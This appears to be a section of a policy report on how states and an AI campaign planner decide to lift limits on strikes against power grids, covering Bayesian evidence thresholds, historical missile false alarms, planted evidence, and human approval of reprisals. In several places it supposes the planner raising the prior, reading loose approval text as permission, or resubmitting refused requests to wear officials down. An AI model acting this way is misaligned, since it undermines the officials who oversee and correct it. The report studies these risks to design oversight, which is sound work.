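Bayes' rule uses three numbers to give the probability of an attack after a report arrives. The prior is the probability before the report. Suppose 2 percent of damaging incidents on A's grid are deliberate attacks by B. The sensitivity is the share of those attacks that the detector reports, here 90 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of all other incidents that it reports as attacks, here 5 percent.

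Out of 10,000 incidents, 200 are attacks, and the detector reports 180 of them. It also wrongly reports 490 of the other 9,800 as attacks. Only 180 of its 670 reports are correct, so one report raises the probability of an attack from 2 percent to 27 percent. Anyone who remembers only that the detector catches 90 percent of attacks will expect a much higher figure.

A second detector with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first's, would confirm 162 of the 180 correct reports but only about 25 of the 490 false ones. When both detectors report an attack, the probability that it is real is therefore 87 percent. If the second detector is fully correlated with the first, perhaps because both read the same satellite image, it repeats all 670 reports and the probability stays at 27 percent. If the correlation is partial, so that the second detector still confirms 162 attacks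 but repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the probability is only 40 percent.

If two AI analysts run on the same model and read the same images, their judgments are probably closer to correlated than to independent. A's staff should therefore count sources of evidence rather than analysts who agree.

The absence of a report is also evidence. If the second detector examines the incident and finds no attack, the probability falls from 27 percent to about 4 percent. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) applies this reasoning to the weeks before Pearl Harbor and concludes that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, but analysts at the time misinterpreted it. In A's case, a deliberate attack might normally come with reconnaissance flights beforehand or a second missile afterward, and their absence should count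 against a finding of attack.

All of these results depend on numbers that A can only estimate. If the false alarm rate is 1 percent instead of 5, a single report gives a probability of 65 percent, and if the rate is 10 percent, it gives 16 percent. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* raises the same difficulty for nuclear sensors. According to its abstract, the evidence behind such estimates may be so thin that the figures are "fuzzy".

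The prior is the easiest number to manipulate. Raising it from 2 to 10 percent takes the probability after one report from 27 to 67 percent, with no change to the sensor data. A higher prior may be justified if B has just lost a battle and threatened the grid. But if the planner sets the prior, it can bring a release closer by raising that number without new evidence. A should have the detector's staff set the prior and require a written reason for each change.

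### Deriving the threshold from the costs

A can derive the threshold from the cost of each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability of a violation, *F* the cost of a false release and *M* the cost of a missed violation. Holding the limit has an expected cost of *pM*, and releasing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Releasing is cheaper when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

The threshold is 50 percent if the two errors are equally harmful, and 90 percent if a false release is nine times as harmful as a missed violation. Two independent reports give a probability of 87 percent, just below the 90 percent threshold, and a third would raise it to about 99 percent. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* proposes a related test, based on prior, detection and false alarm probabilities, for states trying to keep the risk of attack low.

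*F* is easy to underestimate because it includes the whole cascade that follows a false release. Even if both sides have a response factor of only 0.8, a release that does 10 units of harm leads to 50 units in total.

*M* includes the later attacks that B makes because the first one went unanswered. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, B gains 2 points from a single strike and loses 3 in the next round if A responds. If A responds to a share *d* of real strikes, B does not benefit from striking as long as 3*wd* is at least 2, where *w* is the probability of another round. When *w* is 0.9, A must respond to at least 74 percent of strikes. Under a rule that requires reports from two independent detectors, each with 90 percent sensitivity, A responds to 81 percent. Requiring a third report lowers this to 73 percent, which lets B gain slightly from an occasional strike. Better detectors would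 reduce this problem, which grows with each confirmation the rule requires.

The US military already sets different evidence thresholds for missile warnings, depending on how much harm a false warning could do. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes an American instruction from 2011 on these warnings. Warnings of a strategic attack, which could lead to a nuclear response, must be unambiguous. For shorter-range missiles in a theater of war, commanders accept more false reports to get warnings faster, since those warnings mainly help troops protect themselves. Both kinds of warning use many of the same satellites. A could likewise use a low threshold for alerting repair crews and air defenses, and a high one for lifting the limit.

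The same instruction shows how such safeguards can weaken in a war. To prevent accidental messages, operators in the theater system must take two separate actions to send a missile report in peacetime. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to one.

A threshold should also be stated as a number. War on the Rocks described the American option to launch nuclear weapons under attack as depending on "medium or high confidence" in the sensor data. Two officers could easily take that phrase to mean different probabilities.

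### When to decide and when to keep collecting

Evidence about an explosion arrives over hours or days, so A can also wait. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, shows when to stop waiting. Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control*, define it by a running ratio, which is the probability of all the evidence so far if there was an attack, divided by its probability if there was none. A finds an attack if the ratio reaches an upper bound *U*, finds no attack if it falls to a lower bound *L*, and otherwise collects more evidence. To keep the false alarm rate to about *a* and the miss rate to about *b*, A sets

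*U* = (1 − *b*)/*a* and *L* = *b*/(1 − *a*)

With *a* at 1 percent and *b* at 10 percent, *U* is 90 and *L* is about 0.101. In the grid example, each independent report of an attack multiplies the ratio by 18 (90 percent divided by 5 percent), and each report of no attack multiplies it by about 0.105 (10 percent divided by 95 percent).

| Reports so far | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One "attack" | 18 | Keep collecting |
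| One "attack", one "no attack" | 1.9 | Keep collecting |
| Two "attack" | 324 | Find an attack |
| One "no attack" | 0.105 | Keep collecting, narrowly |
| Two "no attack" | 0.011 | Find no attack |

For given error rates, this test needs the fewest observations on average. With a prior of 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49, a ratio of 90 gives odds of 90 to 49, which is a probability of about 65 percent rather than 90. A staff that chose the 1 percent false alarm rate because it sounded strict could therefore lift the limit on evidence that is wrong about a third of the time. Reaching 90 percent requires a ratio of 441, which corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 0.2 percent.

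How long A should wait depends on how much harm the delay would do. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, an intelligence analyst chooses in each period between issuing an alert and waiting for more signals, and the choice depends partly on how much time the response needs before the attack arrives. A reprisal for a wrecked substation has no deadline of this kind, because the damage is already done. A response next week can still punish B, and A's lawyers need time for their inquiry anyway. Delay does some harm if B attacks again in the meantime, but each new attack also produces new evidence. If no more evidence is available and what A has still falls between the two bounds, the limit should stay in force by default.

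### Accident or intention

None of this shows what evidence would reveal B's intentions. *Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) addresses that question in the noisy prisoner's dilemma, using the opponent's past behavior as evidence. Its program, DBS, looks for firm patterns, such as an opponent that always spares after a round of mutual restraint. If the opponent breaks the pattern, DBS counts the breach but keeps acting as if the pattern held. A single return to the pattern resets the count to zero. If the count passes a threshold (4 in the best version), DBS treats the opponent's policy as changed and adapts.

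The threshold has to be this high because accidents can happen several rounds in a row. Au and Nau entered a 2005 tournament in which every move had a 10 percent chance of turning into its opposite. A 200-round game had an 84 percent chance of including accidents in two consecutive rounds, a 16 percent chance of including three in a row, and a less than 2 percent chance of including four.

Au and Nau entered nine versions of DBS in the tournament of 165 programs, and seven finished in the top ten. The table compares the best version with tit-for-tat and with tit-for-two-tats, which strikes only after the opponent strikes twice in a row. The percentages exclude games against teams of colluding programs that some participants entered.

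| Program | Both spare | Program spares, opponent strikes | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best DBS version | 54% | 15% | 408.0 | 3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 55% | 20% | 388.4 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 20% | 388.2 | 33 |

DBS kept the peace about as often as tit-for-two-tats but suffered fewer unanswered strikes. The only two programs that outscored DBS each had 19 helper programs that lowered their own scores to raise the leader's. Those teams averaged 379.9 and 351.7, well below DBS's score.

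The result supports judging an incident against the enemy's record, but it covers only part of A's problem. The tournament's accidents changed moves but never the reports of them, so it tested the equivalent of stray missiles but not of false sensor readings. Many of the programs also followed clear rules, which made their patterns easy to learn. Four unanswered strikes on a real grid could black out a city, whereas in a game they lose a player only a few points.

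Au and Nau also acknowledge that a "hypocrite" could exploit their method, DBS, by playing tit-for-tat most of the time and occasionally striking without provocation. DBS could not distinguish those strikes from accidents.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

The United States has long applied an evidence threshold, known as dual phenomenology, to warnings of nuclear attack. Its system uses infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars, which track the missile. Because the two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects, the same fault is unlikely to mislead both.

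US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that officers held 3,703 routine conferences on sensor readings and related events between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 on possible threats to North America. They held four conferences at the next level, which involved more senior people, and none at the highest level, which would have included the president. None of the possible threats turned out to be an attack, so even the prior of 2 percent in the grid example would have been far too high.

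On 9 November 1979, a test scenario entered the live computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defense command, and its displays showed a mass attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. In a memo to the president, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that other command posts received data directly from the sensors and noticed anomalies within a minute, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. Officers judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Fighters had scrambled, and the president's emergency command plane had taken off.

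In June 1980, a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment replaced zeros with twos in messages about the number of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines because the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had orders to alert them at any indication of attack. Hart and Goldwater report that the command then told the officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's figures should be compared with the direct sensor data before alerting crews.

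In both incidents, the error arose in the computers between the sensors and the commanders. Having two kinds of sensor helped only because officers could see the original readings. A's commanders would need the same access to the data behind a finding that B had attacked, because the planner's summary could contain the error they were trying to catch.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system wrongly indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, checked the readings from other satellites in the same system, and they matched, according to Chatham House. But no radar or telescope confirmed the launches, and Petrov thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50.

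Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that clouds above an American missile base had reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensor. The year after this happened, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup. They explain that at least one of the two viewing angles would then always be free of reflections.

According to the History channel's website, Podvig disputes the common claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war. He says that Petrov could neither order nor stop a launch, and that Soviet procedure required several more confirmations, the last being nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If he is right, the later steps would probably have caught the error even if Petrov had not.

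For a conditional limit, these cases strongly support using independent sensors but offer only weak evidence on how to judge intent. Hundreds of missiles arriving together would leave little doubt that an enemy meant to attack, but a single missile landing next to a barracks could easily be an accident. A can combine electrical fault records with satellite images to confirm that something hit a substation, but it needs other evidence, such as intercepted orders or the weapon's programmed target, to establish B's purpose.

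### Attacks that stay below the threshold

An attacker could also exploit Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles. If B expects A to dismiss small attacks, it will keep its attacks small. In salami tactics, one side gains through many violations, each too small to trigger a response. B can do this without being told the threshold, by starting small and seeing what draws a response.

Kim and colleagues calculated how a deceiver can stay below the threshold of a sequential test that an observer applies to its movements. The deceiver adds false movements and adjusts their size. Although the observer knows what form the deception would take, in simulations the deceiver could mislead it and remain undetected with a probability near 1. The work concerns movement rather than strikes on power stations, but B could use similar mathematics to plan a sabotage campaign.

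A can respond with cumulative scoring. Suppose each apparent strike on the grid adds one point and each quiet night removes some points. The score never falls below zero, and the limit lifts when the score passes 4. The table shows roughly how often B can strike over the long run without lifting the limit.

| Points removed by a quiet night | Share of nights on which B can strike |
|---|---|
| All of them | 80% |
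| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 9% |

The first row uses the same kind of reset as DBS, and B can exploit it by striking on four nights and resting on the fifth. Slower forgetting leaves B less room for deliberate strikes but makes accidents more likely to lift the limit. If accidental strikes happen on 10 percent of nights, as in the tournament, the last setting will eventually lift the limit against an enemy that has never attacked on purpose. Even at 0.2, a run of accidents could lift it. A therefore cannot push B's deliberate strikes much below the accident rate without risking false releases, and it has to revise the setting whenever the accident rate changes, for instance when a heat wave burns out old transformers.

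A cumulative score may also show that B has been attacking, but not which incidents were attacks. A would then struggle to keep its response proportionate to the violation, because it would not know how much of the damage B had caused.

More sophisticated tests allow for an enemy that adapts. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2025) considers an adversary that sees each observation before choosing how to generate the next one, and proves error bounds that hold whatever strategy the adversary uses. The probability of error shrinks exponentially as the number of observations grows. But the adversary must choose from a set of options that the tester knows in advance. If B can make sabotage look exactly like an ordinary transformer failure, no statistical test can distinguish them.

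### Proxies, planted evidence and staged attacks

B can also attack through a militia that it arms but says it does not control. A will be fairly sure that a strike happened and that the militia meant it, but unsure whether B ordered it. If A counted every militia strike as B's and B had ordered only 30 percent of them, the other 70 percent would cause false releases. A local commander who wanted a wider war could also end the limit at any time by ordering a strike. A better test is for A to send B the evidence, demand that it restrain the militia, and treat what happens next as evidence. Continued deliveries of drones would suggest that B consents to the strikes, while a real attempt to stop them would suggest that it does not. B can still gain time by pretending to restrain the militia, and A will make a false release if the militia ignores a sincere order to stop.

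Another danger is that B might plant false evidence, such as forged messages or altered sensor data, so that A breaks the limit and appears to its allies to have done so first. In *Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors* (2019), Li, Mo and Hao studied a detector when an adversary controls some of its sensors. They proved that a voting rule for the detector and a "flip attack" by the adversary are in equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

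Suppose A has five sources with 90 percent sensitivity, and an enemy may have compromised two of them. If A requires three votes for a finding of attack, the two compromised sources cannot produce one alone. But they can also vote no during a real attack. All three honest sources must then report the attack, which happens only 73 percent of the time, slightly below the 74 percent that deterrence required in the earlier example. Requiring only two votes would solve that problem, but the two compromised sources could then lift the limit without any attack.

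An enemy can also make true reports less credible by causing false ones. Hart and Goldwater asked whether American officers could have handled a real attack that came after a burst of erroneous data. If B's decoys raised A's false alarm rate from 5 to 10 percent, the probability that a single report of an attack was true would fall from 27 to 16 percent. A might lower its threshold to remain able to respond, but it would then lift the limit by mistake more often.

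A staged attack is harder to detect because the explosion is real. A third state that wants A and B to fight might stage one, or a faction inside A that wants the limit removed. On the evening before Germany invaded Poland in 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz to create a pretext for war.

Suppose that, of 10,000 incidents on A's grid, B carries out 200 and someone else stages 100 to look like B's work. Sensors that recognize such attacks perfectly will report all 300, so the probability that B is responsible for a reported attack cannot exceed 67 percent, however many sensors detect it. Raising that probability requires evidence that the impostor cannot easily copy, such as a radar track that begins deep inside B's territory. If that evidence exposes 90 of the 100 staged attacks and does not wrongly clear B of any of its own, the probability for the remaining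 210 rises to 95 percent.

B can exploit this caution by blaming every real attack on an impostor. A may be tempted to lower its threshold to, say, 60 percent so that this excuse fails even without good evidence of an attack's origin. Any staged attack whose sensor readings pointed to B would then be enough to lift the limit.

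## Human authorization of reprisals

A government can require a named person to approve each release of a limit, even when a finding has passed the evidence threshold. The law already requires a national-level decision before a reprisal, and for limits that are only policy, A's government may choose who decides. In both cases, the approval is useful only if the person giving it has enough time and information to recognize a bad request.

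### From finding to decision

A procedure for A's planner could combine the legal conditions for a reprisal with the separate detector described earlier. Suppose the detector's staff estimate an 87 percent chance that B deliberately hit a substation. A request for a reprisal would then go through six steps.

1. The detector's staff send the officials their finding, the sensor readings behind it and the number of incidents they examined before reporting this one.
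2. An officer with no part in the campaign writes the best case against the finding, including the most plausible innocent explanation and any evidence that nobody has collected yet.
3. The officials record whether they think B broke the limit, before they see any plan.
4. The planner submits its proposed response, with the targets, the expected civilian harm, the conditions for stopping and the amount by which a release would raise its campaign score. Another staff supplies alternatives, such as a demand for an explanation, more reconnaissance, a strike on a military target that the limit never protected, or no response.
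5. The officials approve the request, refuse it or send it back. A log records what they saw, how long they took, their reasons and the software versions involved, for refusals as well as approvals.
6. If no answer comes, the limit stays.

The third step keeps the officials from starting with an exception the planner has already drafted and justified. They can use the campaign score in the fourth step to see when a release has suddenly become valuable.

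The sixth step needs enforcement outside the planner. A planner that reads approvals as ordinary text might treat "proceed with the operation" as permission to strike substations. A safer design would keep the list of forbidden targets in separate software that accepts changes only with the officials' digital signatures.

*Designing Lawful Military AI*, by Assaad and Dorsey (2025), supports several of these features. It calls for designers to build in auditability from the start and for people to keep the authority to question or override recommendations, particularly when time is short. It also identifies a way to bypass any gate. Maven began as a video-analysis tool, but its operators later used it for targeting, which the original review might not have covered. A's procedure should therefore apply to any software that helps lift a limit, including software A bought for another purpose.

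Review by officials adds little unless they reject many of the false findings. At 87 percent accuracy, 870 of every 1,000 findings are correct and 130 are false. If the officials reject 60 percent of the false findings and 5 percent of the correct ones, they approve about 827 correct findings and 52 false ones, so 94 percent of releases follow a real violation. If they reject only 10 percent of the false findings and none of the correct ones, they approve 117 false findings, and 88 percent of releases follow a real violation, compared with 87 percent without review.

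Refusals also weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, if officials wrongly refused to act on one correct finding in ten, A's response rate would fall from 81 to 73 percent, just below the 74 percent needed for deterrence.

### A lieutenant colonel or the Cabinet

Solomon's *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, published in the Stanford journal GRACE, comes close to proposing a gate for releases. Solomon argues that a language model should never independently initiate, approve or execute the use of force, target nominations or changes to the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire). Lifting A's limit would be a change to those rules. An officer of at least grade O-5 (a lieutenant colonel or a naval commander), or a civilian equivalent, would have to approve the model's output before anyone used it in strategic or crisis-sensitive planning.

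That officer would log the prompt, the output and a brief justification, and would bear legal and ethical responsibility for the outcome. An oversight committee would keep the records for at least five years and could suspend systems. No reprisal could go ahead without approval, so A's limit would stay in place if no one responded.

The British rule on reprisals puts the decision far higher, with the Cabinet. Ministers can weigh the reactions of allies and the risk of a wider war, which a lieutenant colonel may have no authority to consider. But a Cabinet can examine only a few requests, while an officer at headquarters could examine several a day.

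Solomon's log would also be an incomplete record for a reprisal. It would preserve what the model received and produced, but not sensor data the model was never shown or options it was never asked for. The proposal is stricter about propaganda in one respect, since it would require two levels of review for model-written material in influence operations but only one official's approval for a plan that could start a cascade.

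A could combine the two approaches by letting an officer refuse or return a request but letting only ministers approve it. A theater commander might be senior enough to approve an attack on B's air-defense substation, which only policy protects. An attack on the substation that serves homes and a school would always need Cabinet approval.

Requiring senior approval does not guarantee lawful reprisals. The British cabinet that resolved to chain German prisoners in 1942 knew that the Geneva Convention forbade it. People are not naturally calmer than machines, either. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) accepts that revenge, fear and frustration have driven states into reckless wars, and that software without these passions might seem a useful corrective. Renic still opposes relying on it, because leaders who treat the chance of escalation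 as a calculation may stop asking what the violence is for. The argument is philosophical, without experimental evidence, but it supports asking officials to give their own reasons instead of just signing off on the planner's estimate.

### What current policies cover

The main American rule on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department says the directive is meant to reduce the chance that failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons lead to unintended engagements.

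The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it would not ordinarily govern A's planner. It would cover a drone that selected a substation by itself, but not the earlier decision to allow strikes on substations. It also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not cover software that shut down B's grid through a network.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. A department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander might meet by setting a weapon's task in advance. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the term "autonomous weapons" also has no agreed meaning.

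The 2023 text may have changed, so anyone who relies on its wording should check for a later version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities, but does not mention reprisals or conditional limits. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article from the week of the deadline, still treated the revision as a future opportunity.

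According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft of the annual defense bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and from using it to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The rule on planning attacks would cover a campaign planner, but the draft does not explain what the judgment consists of. A commander might satisfy the rule by approving a whole campaign in the morning, even if software lifted a limit that afternoon.

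The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense bill on 10 June. The committee sent it to the full Senate as *S. 4784* (2026). The bill provides for a central repository of incident reports, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Such a repository could eventually show how often officials approve bad recommendations. Congress was still working on the bill in early December 2026.

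Statements about nuclear weapons are firmer but narrower. Jensen and colleagues list seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea are not on the list. Because these statements cover only nuclear use, a government could honor its statement while a planner lifted every conventional limit, and the resulting escalation could bring leaders closer to the nuclear decision.

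### Evidence that people catch a machine's mistakes

Under any of these rules, the person authorizing reprisals could end up approving everything. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, or in spite of better evidence. Dorsey (2025) warns in *Proportionality under Pressure* that militaries often regard errors in advisory software as less serious because they assume human oversight will correct them.

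An early experiment suggests that a person who must approve an automated planner's reprisals may miss its errors. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with fully reliable gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that was occasionally wrong. When the aid failed to report an event, its users responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, users followed it about 65 percent of the time.

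The same researchers later found that people made fewer such errors when held accountable for their accuracy, which supports naming the official who approves a release. They also found that two-person crews did no better than individuals, so a second signature may add little if both officials read the same summary.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a national-security task in which they identified aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI aid. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge of AI and leveled off among those with the most. A short introductory course for ministers could therefore make matters worse by giving them confidence in the planner without the ability to question it. However, the sample represented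 the general public, and officials who decide on war may behave differently.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to the decision to use force in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. People briefly saw images, classified them as enemies or civilians, and then heard a robot's advice, which was random. When the advice contradicted their decision, they usually reversed it, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

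This result is a reason for caution about the third step of A's procedure, because these participants also committed to a judgment before they heard the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) reports a more hopeful result. Designs that made people think before relying on an AI's advice, including one that required an initial decision, reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But participants liked the most effective designs least, so busy officials might press to have them removed. A first judgment probably helps more when officials can return to real evidence, whereas Holbrook's participants had only the memory of an image.

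The laboratory studies use volunteers with little at stake, but military cases suggest the same conclusion. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defense system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. In April 2024, Israeli intelligence officers interviewed by +972 Magazine said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target, although they knew it was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military rejected this account and said that its analysts examined each target independently.

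The pace of recent operations leaves little time for each decision. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped to organize 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Early in that war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data reportedly labeled as a military facility. The wrong label got past whatever human review took place, though this does not show that AI caused the error. Releases should be much rarer than strikes, so A can spend hours reviewing each one.

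Officials may also never learn that they were wrong. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) makes this point about AI advice on whether to go to war, where nobody can observe what would have happened if officials had decided differently. The problem is worse with a false release, because if A strikes B's grid by mistake and B strikes back, B's response will look like proof that A was right about B.

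A can measure its officials' performance in exercises. Airport security agencies insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A's staff could similarly prepare 40 requests based on false findings and mix them with sound ones. If the officials approved 36 of the false requests, they would have caught only 10 percent of the errors. The staff should repeat the exercise with less time and more requests, since officials who catch errors when they aren't rushed may miss them in a crisis.

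### Floods, severed links and attacks during the wait

B can overload the officials who authorize reprisals as well as attack the grid. Suppose A's officials can properly examine three requests a day. If B's saboteurs and decoys produce ten credible incidents a day, each prompting a request, the backlog grows by seven a day and reaches 49 after a week. If the officials try to clear it, each request gets less than a third of the time it needs.

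A flood of requests would lift the limit if unanswered requests were approved automatically. If the limit stays in place until officials answer, a flood protects B, because A's response to a real attack waits in the queue. Examining the most damaging incidents first would help, but B could then keep each attack small. A could also group incidents that share a weapon, a route or a method, and ask the officials to judge them as one campaign.

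A's own planner might also flood the officials with requests. If it can reword and resubmit a request that was refused, a tired official could eventually approve it. A should accept a second request about the same incident only when the detector's staff certify that they have new evidence, and it should show the officials the earlier refusal.

Cutting communications is a cruder method. If A's limit holds whenever the Cabinet is out of reach, B has a reason to jam the link before it strikes. But a default that lifted the limit when the link failed would be worse, since a storm or a broken cable could then trigger a release, and a third state that wanted a wider war could trigger one by cutting the right line. A can instead provide separate links and a list of ministers who may decide if others are missing. It can also wait for the link to return, because it will usually still be able to respond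 to the loss of one substation.

A reprisal delayed too long stops deterring, though. Suppose that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma the probability of another night is 0.9, and B gains 2 points by striking once but later loses 3 if A answers. If A always answers on the third night after a strike, unless the war ends first, B's expected loss is 2.19 points, which is more than it gains, so the strike is still deterred. If A waits until the fourth night, the expected loss falls to 1.97 and B benefits from striking. If A answers only 81 percent of strikes, it has to answer the next night to deter them.

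B may also keep striking while the request is pending. Suppose it strikes on three successive nights and A then approves a single response on the fourth. B has gained an expected 5.42 points and loses only 2.19. If A instead responds on three successive nights, once for each strike, B's expected loss is 5.93, which exceeds its gain. The officials should therefore add each new violation to the pending request instead of treating the whole episode as one violation, but only if the detector has examined the strike. Otherwise, B's accidents would enlarge A's response.

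B can learn the timing by staging one ambiguous incident and watching how long A's forces take to react. Müller and colleagues recall a similar test from 1942, when American codebreakers broadcast a false report of a water shortage on Midway and the Japanese repeated it using the codeword that the Americans wanted to identify. A should therefore keep its officials' working hours and queue secret, even if it publishes the rule that they must approve reprisals.

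B might also use an incident to damage A's alliances. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary in a June letter that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems into harming civilians or friendly forces, so that host countries would restrict American bases and overflights. The letter is about autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations, and it gives no example of such a plot. B might gain in the same way by provoking A into an unjustified blackout. The officials who judge a request should therefore include someone responsible for relations with allies.

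### Automated threats and delegated defenses

A slow and fallible authorization step may make A's threat less believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, tested the opposite approach, in which a government threatens an automatic response that it cannot stop. They surveyed British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia. They found that nuclear threats relying on automated launch systems could be more credible than other threats and could make respondents more willing to back down. Automation raises the risk of an accident, but the enemy can no longer hope that a leader who has given up control will lose nerve.

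The finding shows a real drawback of human authorization, but it probably applies less to threats against a power grid. A nuclear threat is hard to believe because carrying it out could destroy the country that made it. Ministers in A could order a strike on a substation without that risk, so B has less reason to doubt them. Automation also adds credibility only if B believes the reprisal is automatic, and A could not easily prove that its software had no override.

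Automatic reprisals would also make accidents far more frequent. At the 63 percent monthly risk of a false alarm calculated earlier, one would probably hit B without cause within the first month. B's planner would record a deliberate attack and might retaliate automatically before either government met.

A can get some of the benefit of speed by delegating defense to AI and requiring people to authorize reprisals. Air defenses could fire at incoming missiles, and grid software could isolate a damaged line within seconds. Repair crews could move before anyone knew who was responsible. These measures reduce what B gains from an attack, and A can take them without first determining B's intentions.

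"Defensive" is too imprecise a label for such an order. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado was defending against a missile that did not exist. Cyber units sometimes describe an intrusion into the attacker's network as defense, although it could damage B's grid. A better test is whether the act would still be permissible if the alarm were false. Isolating a line in A's own grid passes this test, but disabling a control center in B on suspicion that it directed the attack fails it, so the officials should make that decision.

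## Forgiveness after an established violation

A cascade of reprisals can continue even if officials approve only well-founded ones, because each reprisal is itself a real violation that the other side can correctly establish. Better evidence cannot stop the cascade, so one side has to leave an established violation unanswered.

Forgiveness, in this sense, means holding or restoring a limit despite an established violation. Game theorists have studied three rules for it:

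- Leniency: A waits for a second violation in a row before it responds, as tit-for-two-tats does.
- Generosity: A lets some violations pass, chosen at random, and answers the rest at once. Generous tit-for-tat works this way.
- Contrition: A accepts punishment for its own error without answering it.

### How much restraint generosity restores

Suppose both sides follow generous tit-for-tat. Let *e* be the chance that a side strikes by accident when it means to hold back, and let *q* be the chance that it holds back after an enemy strike. If *p* is the probability that one side spares the other's grid tonight, then for the other side tomorrow

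next *p* = (1 − *e*)*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)

The probability stops changing when *ep* equals *q*(1 − *p*), which gives

*p* = *q*/(*q* + *e*)

Under plain tit-for-tat, a side lets a strike pass only by accident, so the chance of forgiveness, *q*, equals the error rate, *e*, and each side spares the other half the time. If errors affect 1 percent of moves and each side forgives one violation in three, the share of moves on which each spares the other, *p*, rises to 0.333/0.343, or about 97 percent. Restraint then lasts about 100 moves before an error interrupts it, and takes about three moves to return. The average payoff rises from 2.25 to 2.97, close to the 3 that each side would get without errors.

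Restraint depends on both the forgiveness rate and the error rate. Forgiving one violation in ten keeps restraint at 91 percent, but if errors affect 10 percent of moves, even forgiving one in three yields only 77 percent. False reports do slightly less damage than stray missiles, because a side that forgives one violation in three also forgives a third of the falsely reported attacks.

A benefits from forgiving some violations even if B forgives none. If A forgives one violation in three and B plays plain tit-for-tat, A holds back on about 95 percent of nights and B on about 94 percent. A averages 2.92 points and B 2.97. If A also played plain tit-for-tat, it would average only 2.25.

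### The most that A can afford to forgive

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that some unconditional generosity repairs tit-for-tat without exposing a player to exploitation. The usual formula for the limit appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. It uses the four payoffs: *T* for striking an enemy who holds back (5), *R* for mutual restraint (3), *P* for mutual striking (1) and *S* for holding back while the enemy strikes (0). The most generous safe value of *q* is the smaller of

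1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)

With these payoffs, the two terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so A can forgive one violation in three.

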